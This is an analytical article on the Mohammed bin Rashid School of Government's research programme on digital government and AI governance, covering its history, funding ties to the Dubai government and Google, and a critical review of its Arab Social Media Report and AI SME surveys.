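# The Future of Government research programme at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government

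## The school, its researchers and the programme's changing names

The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) is a graduate school of public administration and a policy think tank in Dubai, United Arab Emirates (UAE). It opened in 2005 as the Dubai School of Government, under the patronage of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the UAE, and in cooperation with the Harvard Kennedy School. Fadi Salem, a computer engineer who became a policy scholar, has led most of its research on how digital technology changes Arab governments. That research began with e-government, moved on to social media and now concentrates on artificial intelligence. "Future of Government" is a label for this research, whose formal name and structure have changed several times. It is now based in the Centre for the Future of Government, which was created in October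 2025.

E-government means delivering government services and information online, such as licence renewals on a website. Digital government more broadly means redesigning how government works around data and digital technology, so that two departments might share one record instead of each asking the citizen for the same form. Salem was working with a similar distinction by 2010, when he co-edited the Arabic edition of a book subtitled *From Electronic Government to Information Government*. According to TradeArabia's *DSG launches Arabic edition of e-Government book* (2010), the book's theme was the move from a narrow concern with technology and transactions to a broader view of how information flows inside the public sector, between officials and citizens, and among citizens.

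AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. Here the state makes rules for others as well as using technology itself. *Bridging the AI Divide*, a report by Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem that the school published in October 2025, uses the World Economic Forum's classification of four approaches to governance. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by the harm they might do, and China's regulation of generative AI lays down detailed rules. Canada's voluntary code states principles and leaves companies to work out the details. Japan's guidelines set measurable outcomes without prescribing how to reach them.

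### From the Dubai School of Government to MBRSG

Ashraf Hegazy, who ran Harvard's partnership with the early school, told The National that Harvard staff helped to develop the curriculum, recruit the faculty and design the master's degree in public administration (*Dubai School of Government reduces Harvard link and takes new direction*). The Dubai school paid for the partnership, which was called the Dubai Initiative. According to the school's *Dubai Initiative* page, the money went to fellowships, working papers, conferences and executive courses. An early description by the Talloires Network, an association of universities, lists the school's four main research areas as gender and public policy, public management, youth exclusion and e-government.

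The school's budget came from the government, and it fell by about half after the financial crisis of 2008, according to The National's *Challenges await Dubai School of Government*, an article from the school's sixth year. Seven of the eleven staff with doctorates had left since the previous December, including all three deans. One professor who had left blamed a "lack of resources for research". The newspaper's sources also said that a new procedure for vetting speakers discouraged people from organising events, and that public events had dropped from several a month to less than one. Tariq Lootah, then the school's executive president, replied that he was working to increase academics, events and finances. Some former employees thought the trouble was normal for a young institution.

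The Dubai Initiative closed at the end of 2011. It had supported between eight and fifteen fellows and associates at a time, each doing a year's research on the Middle East. The school planned to replace it with a fellowship that would send selected public servants to Harvard for a week. The National interpreted the change as a new focus on local governance. Salem's group kept publishing through the contraction.

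On 30 June 2013, Emirates 24/7's *Hamdan renames DSG after Mohammed* reported that Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's crown prince, had announced the school's present name, after his father. His statement, which the school posted as *Dubai School of Government Renamed after Sheikh Mohammed*, linked the decision to the UAE's recent shift "from e-Government to Smart Government", which was also changing the official vocabulary for the programme's subject.

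Most people who pass through the school come for executive training. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *2025 Annual Report* lists 833 master's graduates since the first degree began in 2009, and more than 30,000 participants in executive courses. The degrees cover public administration, in English and Arabic versions, and innovation management; a fourth, in public policy, no longer admits students. In May 2026 the school launched a degree whose title includes the programme's current subject, according to Aletihad's *MBRSG introduces Master in Innovation Management and AI Governance* (2026). Executive training consists of short courses and diplomas for officials, including some from abroad. The school designs many of them for a single client, such as a ministry, a police force or the Dubai courts.

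At the school's Policy Council sessions, senior officials and experts discuss one area of policy at a time. In 2025 the school also organised a UN Arab forum on public administration. It has been a "knowledge partner" of the World Governments Summit, an annual gathering in Dubai, since 2013, according to a school press release on Zawya. Its researchers launch reports and speak on panels at the summit, and several of the programme's publications first reached officials there.

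The school's figures for its own activity need some care. In the annual report, the dean puts the number of executive graduates at more than 36,000, while the pages on the twentieth anniversary give "over 30,000 leaders". For 30 customised courses in 2025, the school reports 6,542 participants and 13,640,070 hours of training, or 2,085 hours each, which is a full working year. The total equals five hours for every participant on each of the 417 training days, which would mean that every participant attended every course.

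### One line of work, several names

The programme's earliest dated publication is Salem's *Exploring e-Government Barriers in the Arab States*, a policy brief that the Dubai Initiative issued through Harvard's Belfer Center in December 2006. By January 2011 the work had its own name, the Governance and Innovation Program, under which the school launched the *Arab Social Media Report* (2011), a series on who uses social networks in the region and for what. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, interviewed Salem as the program's director during that year's Arab uprisings.

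The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government argues on its e-government research page that studies from rich countries are often less relevant in developing ones, and that Arab governments that copied foreign practice mostly ended up with wide gaps between expectation and result. The program therefore aimed to do research across the region, bring practitioners together and advise policymakers. Officials, practitioners and researchers from 19 Arab countries took part in its projects. The page lists information technology, social media and open government (opening government data and decisions to the public) as topics, but not artificial intelligence.

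The Governance and Innovation Program kept its name after the school was renamed. In June 2014 it launched the sixth Arab Social Media Report, as the school announced in *Increased Social Media Usage in Arab Region is Enabling Citizen Engagement* (2014). Salem's biographies also list the MENA (Middle East and North Africa) Digital Government Program as another multi-year programme that he founded, but they give no dates. It may have run alongside the older programme instead of replacing it.

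Future Government and Innovation is one of seven areas into which the school's research department divides all its work; the others are education, health, public leadership, social policy and wellbeing, sustainable development, and economic policy. By February 2023, Salem was appearing at the World Governments Summit as lead of the "Future Government and Innovation Group". The school also uses the heading in its online catalogue, where it has filed the 2011 social media report along with papers on blockchain networks and Morocco's justice system. The *Future Government and Innovation* page on the school's website listed 65 publications in the autumn of 2026, so the track remains in use alongside the new Centre.

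The website's list of topics for the track includes "artificial intelligence in government". In an almost identical paragraph that the school later printed in *Bridging the AI Divide*, the phrase is "artificial intelligence governance". This small edit extends the subject from officials' use of AI to the rules for everybody else.

The Centre dates from the school's twentieth anniversary in October 2025. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mansoor bin Mohammed attends MBRSG 12th Masters graduation* presents it as the chief initiative in a new strategy, MBRSG 33, and calls it the "Center for Future of Government Research". The school's annual report uses "Center for the Future of Government", and other pages use other variants. These are probably different translations of one Arabic name, which means roughly "centre for research on the futures of governments".

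Much of the Centre's work was already under way when it opened. The school placed an existing AI Governance Research Initiative under it, together with GRASP, a database that links AI risks to ways of reducing them. Before the Centre existed, the school had also published a survey of AI use among Dubai's government employees in April 2025 and a proposal for a UAE AI safety institute in July. Salem, who directs the Centre, said in November 2026 that it was based on more than 20 years of research in digital governance, AI and future policy, according to Al Bayan's *«محمد بن راشد للإدارة الحكومية» تطلق برامج بحثية وتدريبية بشراكات دولية* (2026). The 2006 brief supports this claim for digital governance, but the early descriptions of the programme do not support so long a history in AI.

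### Fadi Salem and the Policy Review

The continuity comes more from one person, Fadi Salem, than from an institution. Salem took a degree in computer engineering at the University of Aleppo and a master's in information systems management at the London School of Economics. Before he joined the Dubai School of Government, he worked in the Executive Office of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, where he advised senior leaders on technology policy and the digital economy, according to the school's profile, *Dr. Fadi Salem*. The sheikh was promoting Arab e-government, which Salem went on to research at the school. Salem was also an editor of two technology periodicals.

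He also held research posts at Harvard's Belfer Center and at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore. He edited the 2010 book with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who ran a research centre at the Singapore school; David Lazer, who directed a programme at Harvard; and Yasar Jarrar, a PricewaterhouseCoopers consultant who now sits on MBRSG's board of trustees. Salem began a doctorate in public policy at Oxford in 2014, well after becoming a programme director, and completed it at the university's Blavatnik School of Government.

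By 2023 Salem sat on the AI ethics advisory board of the Dubai Digital Authority, which runs the emirate's digital services. The UN Secretary-General has since appointed him to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration, a UN advisory group, according to the alumni profile *Fadi Salem* by St Antony's College, Oxford. He also co-chairs a UNESCO alliance of public administration schools that works on AI, and he co-directs GRASP. These posts show that governments and international bodies want his advice, but not what it has changed.

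Salem is the founding editor-in-chief of the school's policy journal, the *Dubai Policy Review*. St Antony's College now lists the journal as *The Policy Review*. The change seems recent, because an undated biography from the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation describes him as head of the new research centre but still uses the journal's older title. The journal gives the programme its own outlet, alongside the school's reports and outside academic publishers. Salem also directs the department whose researchers would be natural contributors, so publication there is weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than an article in an independent journal.

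### Who pays, and what independence that leaves

The school's managers wrote that "The School is part of the Government of Dubai" in the statement that accompanies the *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government 2019-2020 Report* (2020) from PRME, a United Nations initiative for management schools. The school also belongs to the ruler's charitable foundation, the Mohammed Bin Rashid Al Maktoum Global Initiatives. The crown prince appoints the trustees. Under his 2024 decision, which the government published as Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues decision on Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government* (2024), the head of Dubai's Government Human Resources Department chairs the board, and the Executive Council and the Digital Authority have seats.

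The overlap extends to individual studies. The school worked with the same Human Resources Department on its 2025 survey of AI use among Dubai's government employees. The department's director-general therefore chaired the school while his department co-produced a study of the workforce it helps to manage. This arrangement gives researchers access that an outsider would struggle to get, and more than 1,500 employees took part, but it also means that the survey is not an outside audit. The school's training business creates a similar overlap, since the customers in its *Fact Sheet* include Dubai's Executive Council, the ruler's Executive Office and the government's digital agency, all potential subjects of research on digital government.

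Outside organisations fund part of the research. For 2025 the school reports 3.4 million in cash and 2.4 million in kind. It doesn't name the currency or give a total research budget, so the share covered by outsiders is unknown. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded *Bridging the AI Divide*. Al Bayan also reports that the school has research programmes with Google, Microsoft and Meta, and that the Dubai Future Foundation, a state body, supports the AI Atlas, a planned map of AI uses. The companies sell AI to governments and have a stake in how governments regulate it. Government use of AI and AI regulation are two of the programme's main topics.

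In a disclaimer at the front of *Bridging the AI Divide*, Alkhoudi and colleagues describe themselves as independent researchers in the school's Policy Research Department and state that their views do not necessarily reflect those of the school or of Google.org. The disclaimer identifies the funder and who is responsible for the text. It does not state who chose the questions, whether the funder or any government office saw a draft, or whether either could have asked for changes. A reader would need to know these things before fully accepting the description "independent".

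State patronage has not kept the programme from criticising governments. When it launched the 2014 social media report, the school said that public services in most Arab countries suffered from "mounting deficiencies" in quality, efficiency and accessibility. That is a blunt finding for a government school to publish, though criticising most of the Arab world is less risky for a Dubai institution than criticising Dubai.

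## The Arab Social Media Report and the early work on digital government

In his early work at the school, Salem asked why e-government so often disappointed. He and Yasar Jarrar wrote in the book chapter *Learning from Failure* that a considerable share of large e-government projects had effectively failed over the previous decade. They thought the promise that technology would transform the public sector in developing countries was over-ambitious, and that neither practitioners nor scholars understood the failures well enough. They examined why such projects failed in Arab states.

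Trust was one recurring theme. The UAE was rich and ranked high on measures of e-government readiness, and its people were comfortable with digital technology. But the government's push for electronic voting in the country's first elections still met with doubts, as Salem (2007) noted in *Enhancing Trust in E-Voting Through Knowledge Management*. In *Government 2.0?*, Salem and Jarrar (2010) looked at trust and collaboration inside the UAE public sector to examine the hope that the internet would make government more collaborative. The question mark in the title fairly reflects the programme's view at this stage that having the technology did not guarantee that people would cooperate through it.

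### Counting users

The Arab Social Media Report started in January 2011 with an edition on Facebook. The Dubai School of Government planned it as a quarterly, but only six editions had appeared by June 2014. The first edition covered all 22 Arab countries, plus Iran and Israel. Salem and Racha Mourtada, a research associate at the school, wanted to know how fast social networks were growing, who used them, and whether income, age, internet access or internet freedom explained the differences between countries.

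Their basic measure was penetration, the number of users divided by the population. They told Knowledge at Wharton that richer countries generally had higher penetration but that internet freedom made no difference, which surprised Salem. The UAE, Bahrain and Qatar restricted the internet and still had some of the highest Facebook penetration in the world. About 75% of Arab users were between 15 and 29, and men outnumbered women by about two to one.

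The number of accounts is only a rough guide to the number of people. In Djibouti and Iraq, Facebook penetration was higher than internet penetration, and Mourtada inferred that people were connecting by mobile phone. Salem later told Knowledge at Wharton that in Syria "probably everyone has two accounts", one in their own name and a spare.

The second edition, the Dubai School of Government's *Civil Movements* (2011), added Twitter and Turkey. Twitter users were harder to count. Salem's team estimated that the region had 1,150,292 active users, defined as people who tweeted at least once every two weeks. To estimate the total number of users, they applied a worldwide ratio of 200 million accounts to 35 million active ones, or about 5.7 to one. Global Wire Associates' *Arab Social Media Use Drastically Increased in 2011, Report Says* (2011) gives the result as 6,567,280. This figure assumes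 that Arab users abandoned their accounts at the same rate as users elsewhere, and it is less precise than its seven digits suggest.

The Facebook figures made the headlines. The number of users in the Arab countries rose by about 30%, from 21,377,282 on 5 January 2011 to 27,711,503 on 5 April, during the uprisings that became known as the Arab Spring. Growth over the same months of 2010 had been 18%, according to The National's *Facebook and Twitter key to Arab Spring uprisings* (2011).

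The school's press release, which Al Bawaba published as *Arab Facebook users reach 27.7 million* (2011), said that growth was fastest in the countries with unrest, but the percentages in The National do not support this. Egypt grew by 29%, Tunisia by 17% and Bahrain by 15%, all below the regional figure. Growth rates did rise from the year before, more than doubling in Egypt (from 12%) and Bahrain (from 6%), while Tunisia's rose from 10%, roughly in line with the region. In Libya the number of users fell by 76%. The newspaper suggested that many people had fled the fighting, and the regime had also tried to cut the country's internet connection.

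### The March 2011 survey

Salem's team also ran a survey in Egypt and Tunisia over three weeks in March 2011, because user counts could not show what people did on Facebook. Nearly nine in ten respondents said people had used Facebook mainly to organise protests or spread awareness of them, though the press release gives the figure as around 85%.

According to Al Bawaba, the respondents were describing how people in their country had used social media during the movements, so the figure of nearly nine in ten could include people who had never organised anything. The National instead reported that these respondents "were using Facebook" for these purposes themselves. The category was also broad, covering both organising a march and passing on news about one.

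Just over 200 people in Egypt and Tunisia took part. The team polled them on Facebook, according to Wamda's *Arab Social Media Report Volume Two* (2011), so the results describe Facebook users and leave out most Egyptians and Tunisians. This affects some findings more than others. For example, it is hardly surprising that more of these Facebook users said they had got information about the protests from social media (88% of the Egyptians and 94% of the Tunisians) than from foreign media (57% and 48%).

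The answers about censorship are more informative. 28% of the Egyptian respondents and 29% of the Tunisians thought the authorities had disrupted the protesters' efforts by blocking Facebook. About twice as many, 56% and 59%, thought the block had helped the movement by motivating protesters and drawing in newcomers. Salem later said that this reaction had persuaded many governments in the region to stop cutting off the internet and regulate it more subtly. He may be right about the change in policy, but the survey recorded only what users thought, which doesn't show why governments changed course.

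A third finding was that all but one of the protests that people called for on Facebook took place, according to The National. A few months earlier, Salem had told Knowledge at Wharton that some calls for a "Day of Rage" had come to nothing, and he named both Algeria and Syria. The two accounts could be consistent if the report counted a different set of calls, or if it counted later protests in those countries as successes. A list of such calls easily misses the ones nobody answered, because few people remember them.

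Salem's explanation for the failures is more useful than the success rate. The organisers in Egypt had been activists for at least a year and people trusted them, whereas the group behind the Syrian call was abroad and almost unknown. Results on the same platform depended on who was using it, much as one would expect from the e-government work.

### Did social media cause the uprisings?

Salem and Mourtada made a qualified version of this claim. In their report, they called social media's contribution "still debatable" but also wrote that it played a "critical role" in mobilising people and shaping opinion. Mourtada told Knowledge at Wharton that the tools were perhaps a catalyst but "not necessarily the actual instigator", because the grievances were already there. The report's strongest argument was that many of the calls to protest first appeared on Facebook, so it must have been a factor.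 That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large a factor Facebook was or whether the organisers would have found another way.

Salem sometimes went further. To explain how online plans could fill the streets in Egypt, he reasoned that 5 million Facebook users, each with five or six offline contacts, meant that about 30 million people knew what was happening, and that it would be enough if only 100,000 of them turned up. This calculation assumes that no two users share a contact, that none of the contacts is already on Facebook, and that every user saw the call and passed it on. The number who knew must have been much lower, though it could still have been large enough to support his argument.

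The penetration figures fit poorly with a simple claim that Facebook use caused the uprisings. Of the three countries with the highest Facebook use (the UAE, Bahrain and Qatar), only Bahrain had an uprising. Yemen and Syria had very few Facebook users, as Salem pointed out, and both had serious revolts in 2011.

Gadi Wolfsfeld and his colleagues published a more systematic challenge, *Social Media and the Arab Spring* (2013), using political, media and protest data from 20 Arab countries and the Palestinian Authority. They argued that understanding the role of social media in collective action requires first considering the political environment, and that a large increase in the use of new media is much more likely to follow a large amount of protest than to precede it. Their data strongly supported both claims.

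If Wolfsfeld's argument about the order of events is right, the 30% rise in Facebook users is mostly a consequence of the uprisings. The school's findings are compatible with this. According to Wamda's summary of the second edition, the protests led to the rise in Facebook use. The Twitter data have a similar pattern. Tweets about Egypt peaked around the day that President Hosni Mubarak stepped down, and those about Tunisia peaked in mid-January, weeks after the demonstrations there began, as people followed the news. But Wolfsfeld's argument is about large increases in use, so it does not rule out that a small number of organisers already on Facebook made a real difference.

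Other researchers questioned how much credit social media should get compared with older media. Lawrence Pintak, a former CBS correspondent in the Middle East, thought that social media had allowed Egyptian activists to organise but that television "brought the masses out into the streets". To separate such effects, researchers need records of behaviour as well as opinions. The United States Institute of Peace's *Blogs and Bullets II* used data from bit.ly, a link-shortening service, to test the claims of both optimists and sceptics. Such data have gaps, but they do not depend on people's memories or their beliefs about other people's motives.

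### Women, language and opinion

The third edition, by Mourtada, Salem and colleagues, used data from the middle of 2011 and a new regional survey to study women's empowerment. It began from the fact that women had been prominent in the protests yet made up only about a third of Arab Facebook users. The school's gender policy researchers also worked on the survey. Mourtada and Salem later said that the main barriers were social and cultural limits on women's participation in general, and that literacy and technical skill mattered little. Mourtada added that people using social media already tended to have a certain level of education and skill. A survey of such people is likely to understate how far a lack of education keeps other women offline.

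One of Salem's more striking claims has a similar problem. He told Knowledge at Wharton in 2012, the year of the fourth edition, that social media users across the region had "almost identical points of view" on many things, while non-users disagreed. Men and women also gave similar answers online. Both researchers thought that social media might be making opinions more alike, but young, educated people may have agreed with each other before they joined, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Users also said that the main effect of social media on their culture was to make them more tolerant of other views, though people may overstate their own tolerance.

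The evidence for a change in language is stronger. English had been more common than Arabic at the beginning of 2011, but by May 2012, when the region had 43 million Facebook users, most users across the different platforms preferred Arabic. Salem concluded that social media had spread from an educated elite to the general public. That made it a plausible way for governments to reach citizens, and Mourtada said the programme had already worked closely with governments in the region on guidelines for official use. The researchers were therefore helping to promote a practice that they later evaluated.

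### Back to public services

The fifth edition dealt with education. The sixth, *Citizen Engagement and Public Services in the Arab World* (2014), returned to the programme's original subject and built on *New Frontiers for Citizen Engagement*, the school's study of social media in the UAE's federal public services. Salem's team hoped that citizens would help design services as well as use them. In earlier regional research, they had found that people whose governments regularly asked for their suggestions rated services much higher. This may be because consultation improves services, or because well-run agencies are more likely to consult.

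In the new survey, 55% of respondents strongly supported using social media to design and deliver services. But only 2% turned to social media first for information about a service, compared with 30% who used a search engine and 27% who went to a government website. Most respondents (57%) had never given the government feedback through any channel.

Of the respondents, 63% visited government social media pages at least once a week. Among these visitors, 74% went mainly to get information and 10%, the next largest group, mainly to give feedback. Salem's team wrote that the information-seekers made up "just over half" of all respondents, but 74% of 63% is about 47%. They may also have used the pages in other ways, since the survey recorded only their primary use. Still, information flowed mostly from government to citizen, as it had on the older e-government websites. The team suspected that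 people did not trust officials to respond.

These percentages do not represent Arab citizens in general. About 95% of the respondents used social media, while the report put regional penetration at 22%. The team also warned that many people who reported frequent visits may have had a few prominent accounts in mind. The wider public therefore probably used government pages less than the survey implies, which makes the weak interest in giving feedback more significant.

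### From feedback to data

The sixth edition also began to outline a different approach, in which agencies could learn what people thought by analysing their social media conversations, without waiting for them to fill in a form. While 11% of respondents had commented on an official government account, 39% discussed government services on Facebook from their own accounts. Around three-quarters agreed that analysing aggregate social media data would help governments understand their needs.

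Few organisations were ready to make advanced use of information from social media. Of the respondents, 27% said their own organisations collected none, and only 10% chose the most advanced level, at which staff analyse trends to assess needs and find new ideas. Training for government employees was the most popular reform, with 68% support. About 45% wanted governments to be more open about how they used the data they collected. Salem's team shared this concern and warned that the same technology made it easier than ever for governments and companies to misuse personal information.

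A companion series, *The Arab World Online*, followed the spread of the internet. Its 2014 edition covered internet and mobile use. The 2017 edition dealt more broadly with digital transformation and social trends, judging by its subtitle in the school's catalogue. The Arab Social Media Report also broadened its subject that year. Its title paired social media with the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that collect and send data, and its subtitle referred to "data-driven policymaking", the use of such data to design and adjust policy. This changes the citizen's part in policymaking, because people choose whether to comment on a ministry's Facebook page, while a connected electricity meter sends its readings automatically.

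## AI adoption in the Arab region: company surveys, the AI Atlas and training for officials

The programme came to AI through its work on data and the digital economy. In *Bridging the AI Divide*, Alkhoudi and colleagues write that they built on six years of earlier research. A companion report by Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem, *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE*, describes that work as regional research on digital transformation, innovation policy and governance, so AI was at most one part of it.

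The clearest forerunner is MBRSG's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Impact in Dubai* (2023), a Microsoft-supported study with the Dubai Digital Authority. Its survey covered AI adoption, digital transformation, data, blockchain and remote work, according to Zawya's *MBRSG launches major report on advancing AI impact on the digital economy*. After the public launch, MBRSG held a closed session for Dubai government bodies on what ChatGPT and similar tools meant for them. That year the school also published a study of small firms in the UAE with the Ministry of Economy and Google's backing.

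Salem also founded an AI Governance Initiative, according to the undated biography in MBRF's *Director of Policy Research Department, Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government*. In December 2024 he listed four lines of AI work for a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference: AI governance and competitiveness in the region, ethics courses, the mapping of global AI risks, and generative AI in the public workforce. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *WS #100 Integrating the Global South in Global AI Governance* (2024).

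The work on governance and competitiveness began with a grant from Google.org. The survey of companies opened on 11 June 2024, and the school expected to publish the findings that year, according to Aletihad's *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, Google collaborate to empower AI SMEs* (2024). Salma Alkhoudi, the head researcher, presented results that December. The UAE report came out in April 2025, and the school launched the regional report on 8 December 2025. The regional report's figures therefore describe companies in 2024, and those on generative AI are the most out of date. A quarter of firms were then using generative AI only in individual projects.

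### What the companies reported

The survey covered 327 "AI and digital" SMEs in the six Gulf monarchies, Morocco, Jordan, Egypt and Tunisia. Some sold AI products, while others used AI in an existing business such as finance or energy. Of these firms, 69% rated their country's AI ecosystem good (45%) or excellent (24%), and about 9% rated it poor or worse. They were less satisfied with specific parts of the ecosystem. Only about a third called the digital infrastructure excellent, and funding got the worst ratings.

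About 88% said they had the skilled staff they needed, although the school had spoken of "talent gaps" at the launch. Alkhoudi and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A firm with a small pilot project needs only two or three specialists, but it might struggle to find people for anything larger.

In the report, 93.9% of firms had never registered a patent or other intellectual property outside their home country (93% in the launch statement; MBRSG, 2025). About 43% said that someone had stolen or misused their intellectual property, 36.2% at home and 6.3% both at home and abroad. Another 53.3% had not experienced this, which leaves about 4% unaccounted for. The question covered any "digital assets, inputs or outputs", so a copied feature could count as well as stolen code. Most of the infringement happened at home, so foreign patents would have done little to prevent it.

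Firms could select more than one effect of regulation. The most common complaints were higher operating costs (22.6%) and slower innovation (21.2%), and over 15% said the rules prevented them from pursuing some ideas. But 29.1% thought regulation made AI more secure and trustworthy, 28.1% that it improved access to markets and 21.9% that it made AI fairer. Firms wanted their governments to invest in AI research (25.5%), provide education and training (24.4%), adopt clear and supportive regulation (22.3%) and offer financial incentives (17.9%).

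The percentages for what firms wanted from government are probably too low. Each firm chose three government actions, so the shares of firms should add up to nearly 300% across the full list, but these four items add up to only 90%. They look like shares of all the choices made rather than of firms. If so, and if every firm used its three choices, about three-quarters of firms wanted more research investment and two-thirds wanted clearer rules, compared with the "nearly one-quarter" stated in the report for clearer rules.

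The answers on costs and benefits seem to have the same problem. At the forum, Alkhoudi mentioned a fourth benefit, greater consumer confidence, at around 17%, which brings the total for benefits to about 96%. Figures of 29% on one list and 23% on the other therefore don't show that more firms saw the benefit than the cost, because firms may have ticked more boxes on one list.

Alkhoudi concluded that the region "isn't suffering from over-regulation, it's suffering from regulatory uncertainty". The survey gives this some support, since about 63% of firms said that uncertainty about the rules limited their work on AI ethics and compliance. Oddly, 133 firms called themselves very familiar with AI regulation and only 31 with data regulation, although in the UAE, at least, most of the binding law concerns data and the AI ethics guidelines are voluntary. The researchers suggest that firms had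 heard more about their countries' well-publicised AI strategies. If so, many firms were confusing a strategy with a regulation, which is also a sign of uncertainty.

Differences between countries' rules may be a bigger problem than the report suggests. It says that about a third of firms operating across borders had trouble with inconsistent regulation, but that figure (31.5%) is a share of all firms. Alkhoudi told the forum that the vast majority of firms without trouble were too small to have tried expanding abroad. If four in five of the firms without trouble had never tried, then about 70% of those that did try had trouble.

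On ethics, about 73% of firms said they had at least partly introduced risk assessments for their AI systems, but only 24.8% said they had fully introduced outside evaluation. The firms assessed themselves, and nobody checked their answers. The published report gives a figure of about 4% for full implementation of record-keeping, but Alkhoudi had told the forum that this figure was higher than the one for outside evaluation.

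### How far the sample reaches

Of the firms surveyed, 25.1% were from the UAE. About 55 each were from Saudi Arabia and Morocco, 28 were from Bahrain, and only 19 were from Egypt, by far the most populous of the ten countries. Tunisia's 1.5% amounts to five firms, so one firm's answer changes its result by 20 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the sample came from the Gulf, so the 69% who rated their ecosystem well are mostly firms in rich countries with large state programmes for AI. The figure would probably be lower if the countries were weighted by population.

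Alkhoudi and colleagues do not explain how they recruited the firms, but at least part of the recruitment was an open call. When the project began, Salem invited "all startups and SMEs in the AI and digital transformation space" to take part, according to HiDubai Focus' *MBRSG and Google.org Join Forces for Groundbreaking AI Research in MENA Region*. Firms that answer such a call are likely to be more interested in AI and better connected to government than those that don't. The researchers acknowledge that the sample leans towards young technology companies that already work in the cloud.

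This matters most for the UAE report, which says that 99% of "UAE AI SMEs" use or are exploring generative AI. The figure describes 81 firms that work in AI or digital services, but a hurried reader could take it for a finding about ordinary businesses because the report introduces SMEs as 94% of the country's companies. About 43 of the firms (53.1%) were in Dubai, according to the school's launch statement, MBRSG (2025). Middle East AI News' *Dubai boasts 800 AI companies* reports more than 800 AI companies in that city.

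The UAE report's main claim is that the country's ecosystem is "no longer comparable to its regional peers", but some of the evidence is thin. In the UAE, 73% of firms had at least piloted machine learning, against roughly 65% in the whole sample, or about 62% with the UAE firms excluded. Even in a random sample of this size, chance could produce that 11-point gap. The difference in intellectual property theft is larger (32% in the UAE and about 46% elsewhere). The school thought stronger enforcement was the likely reason, but the survey did not measure enforcement.

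The report also says that UAE firms have escaped the region's basic problems with infrastructure. It gives 19.9% as the share of firms in the region with unreliable internet and 16.7% as the share with unreliable electricity. In the regional report, nearly the same figures refer to the cost of electricity and the cost of internet access. Elsewhere the researchers write that most UAE firms "likely answered 'No'" to the question on conflicting regulations, although they had the survey responses. These slips do not change the broad picture, since few would doubt that the UAE has better power and internet supplies than most of its neighbours, but they make the smaller differences hard to trust.

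The 81 firms' answers are more useful as a guide to the problems AI companies face in a rich Gulf state. The firms worried about the price of specialised chips and large-scale storage. Their main sources of money were venture capital and corporate partners, at nearly 30% each. Over 75% said that a lack of in-house expertise limited their work on AI ethics. The government school's researchers also criticise national policy directly, complaining that internet calls and virtual private networks, which firms elsewhere take for granted, are costly or restricted in the UAE.

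### Taking standards and building models

*Bridging the AI Divide* describes companies but also makes a political argument, that many Arab states have been "standard-takers rather than standard-makers", working within AI rules that others wrote. It describes a circle in which small firms have to cope with unsuitable rules and weak infrastructure, and their governments have too little influence abroad to get the region's needs into the next set of rules.

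The evidence for this comes mainly from documents, "dozens" of interviews, workshops and policy roundtables. Those thanked by name include officials from Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Oman and Qatar, and investors and company executives. Alkhoudi told the forum that when the researchers asked whether Arab countries had a seat at the table, the answer was "yes and no". International meetings were open to them, but often only one Arab country attended, and its contributions were not always taken seriously.

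The survey does not test the argument. Firms answered questions about their own governments' regulations, so the costs they reported could come from local rules that no foreign body had influenced. One of the documentary facts is also in doubt. According to the regional report, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are the only Arab states to have adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the UAE report calls the UAE a signatory.

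Gilles Fayad, an adviser to the standards arm of the IEEE, an international engineering association, told the same panel that anyone can join the IEEE's working groups and that countries which do not contribute can hardly expect standards to reflect their values (captions from IGF, 2024). He also pointed to Europe, which mostly consumes AI made elsewhere but gained influence through its data protection law. Companies everywhere adapted to that law because they wanted European customers. Arab states could try the same, but only if they agreed on common rules. Several of Alkhoudi's interviewees doubted that a shared language and identity were enough to produce such agreement.

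Alkhoudi and colleagues also think that most Arab states would do better to apply AI to particular regional problems than to compete in building large general-purpose models. Training such models takes computing power, specialists and capital, which are concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies. They cite a forecast that the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa together will account for only 2–3% of world spending on AI by 2028, though they note that it may leave out recent Gulf investments. They would judge a country more by the practical benefits it gets from AI than by how many start-ups or patents it has.

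They also use the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly built a strong model for $6 million, as evidence that bigger is not always better. This example can also support the opposite conclusion, because more countries can afford to build a model when the price falls. The stronger objection is that a ministry that builds its services on a foreign model becomes dependent on the developer's choices about language, safety and data, which is a form of standard-taking. The UAE report partly avoids this problem, since the UAE already has its own open models, Falcon and Jais. It recommends that the country now focus on using models, with computing credits for companies and test environments for AI agents. It also proposes an independent AI ethics council, help with patents abroad and a regional framework for cooperation under UAE leadership.

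MBRSG's *Charting AI Governance Future in the Arab Region*, a policy roadmap from February 2026, sets out recommendations for the wider region. It aims to help Arab countries work within existing rules and strengthen their ability to shape future ones. It proposes clearer regulation, mechanisms for responsible AI, closer alignment of rules across borders, and support for infrastructure, talent, research, capital and intellectual property. Most of these proposals match complaints in the survey. The case for cross-border alignment is particularly good, because alignment would help firms that want to expand and give Arab governments a larger market to bargain with.

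### Google's interest in the findings

Google had commercial reasons to care about this research. Organisations that follow the advice to build applications need AI models and computing power, both of which Google sells, and consistent rules across the region would also lower Google's compliance costs.

Google was an active partner in the research. On the forum panel, its regional policy director, Martin Roeske, thanked the school for "this research that we have done together". In 2025 Salem and Alkhoudi presented the work to senior regulators from the region at Google's London offices, according to Google's *Powering Responsible AI Policy Across MENA* (2025). Other sessions at the event promoted cloud computing as a route to economic growth. After an earlier meeting in the series, Google advertised its policy advice, which included "100% adoption of cloud-first policies".

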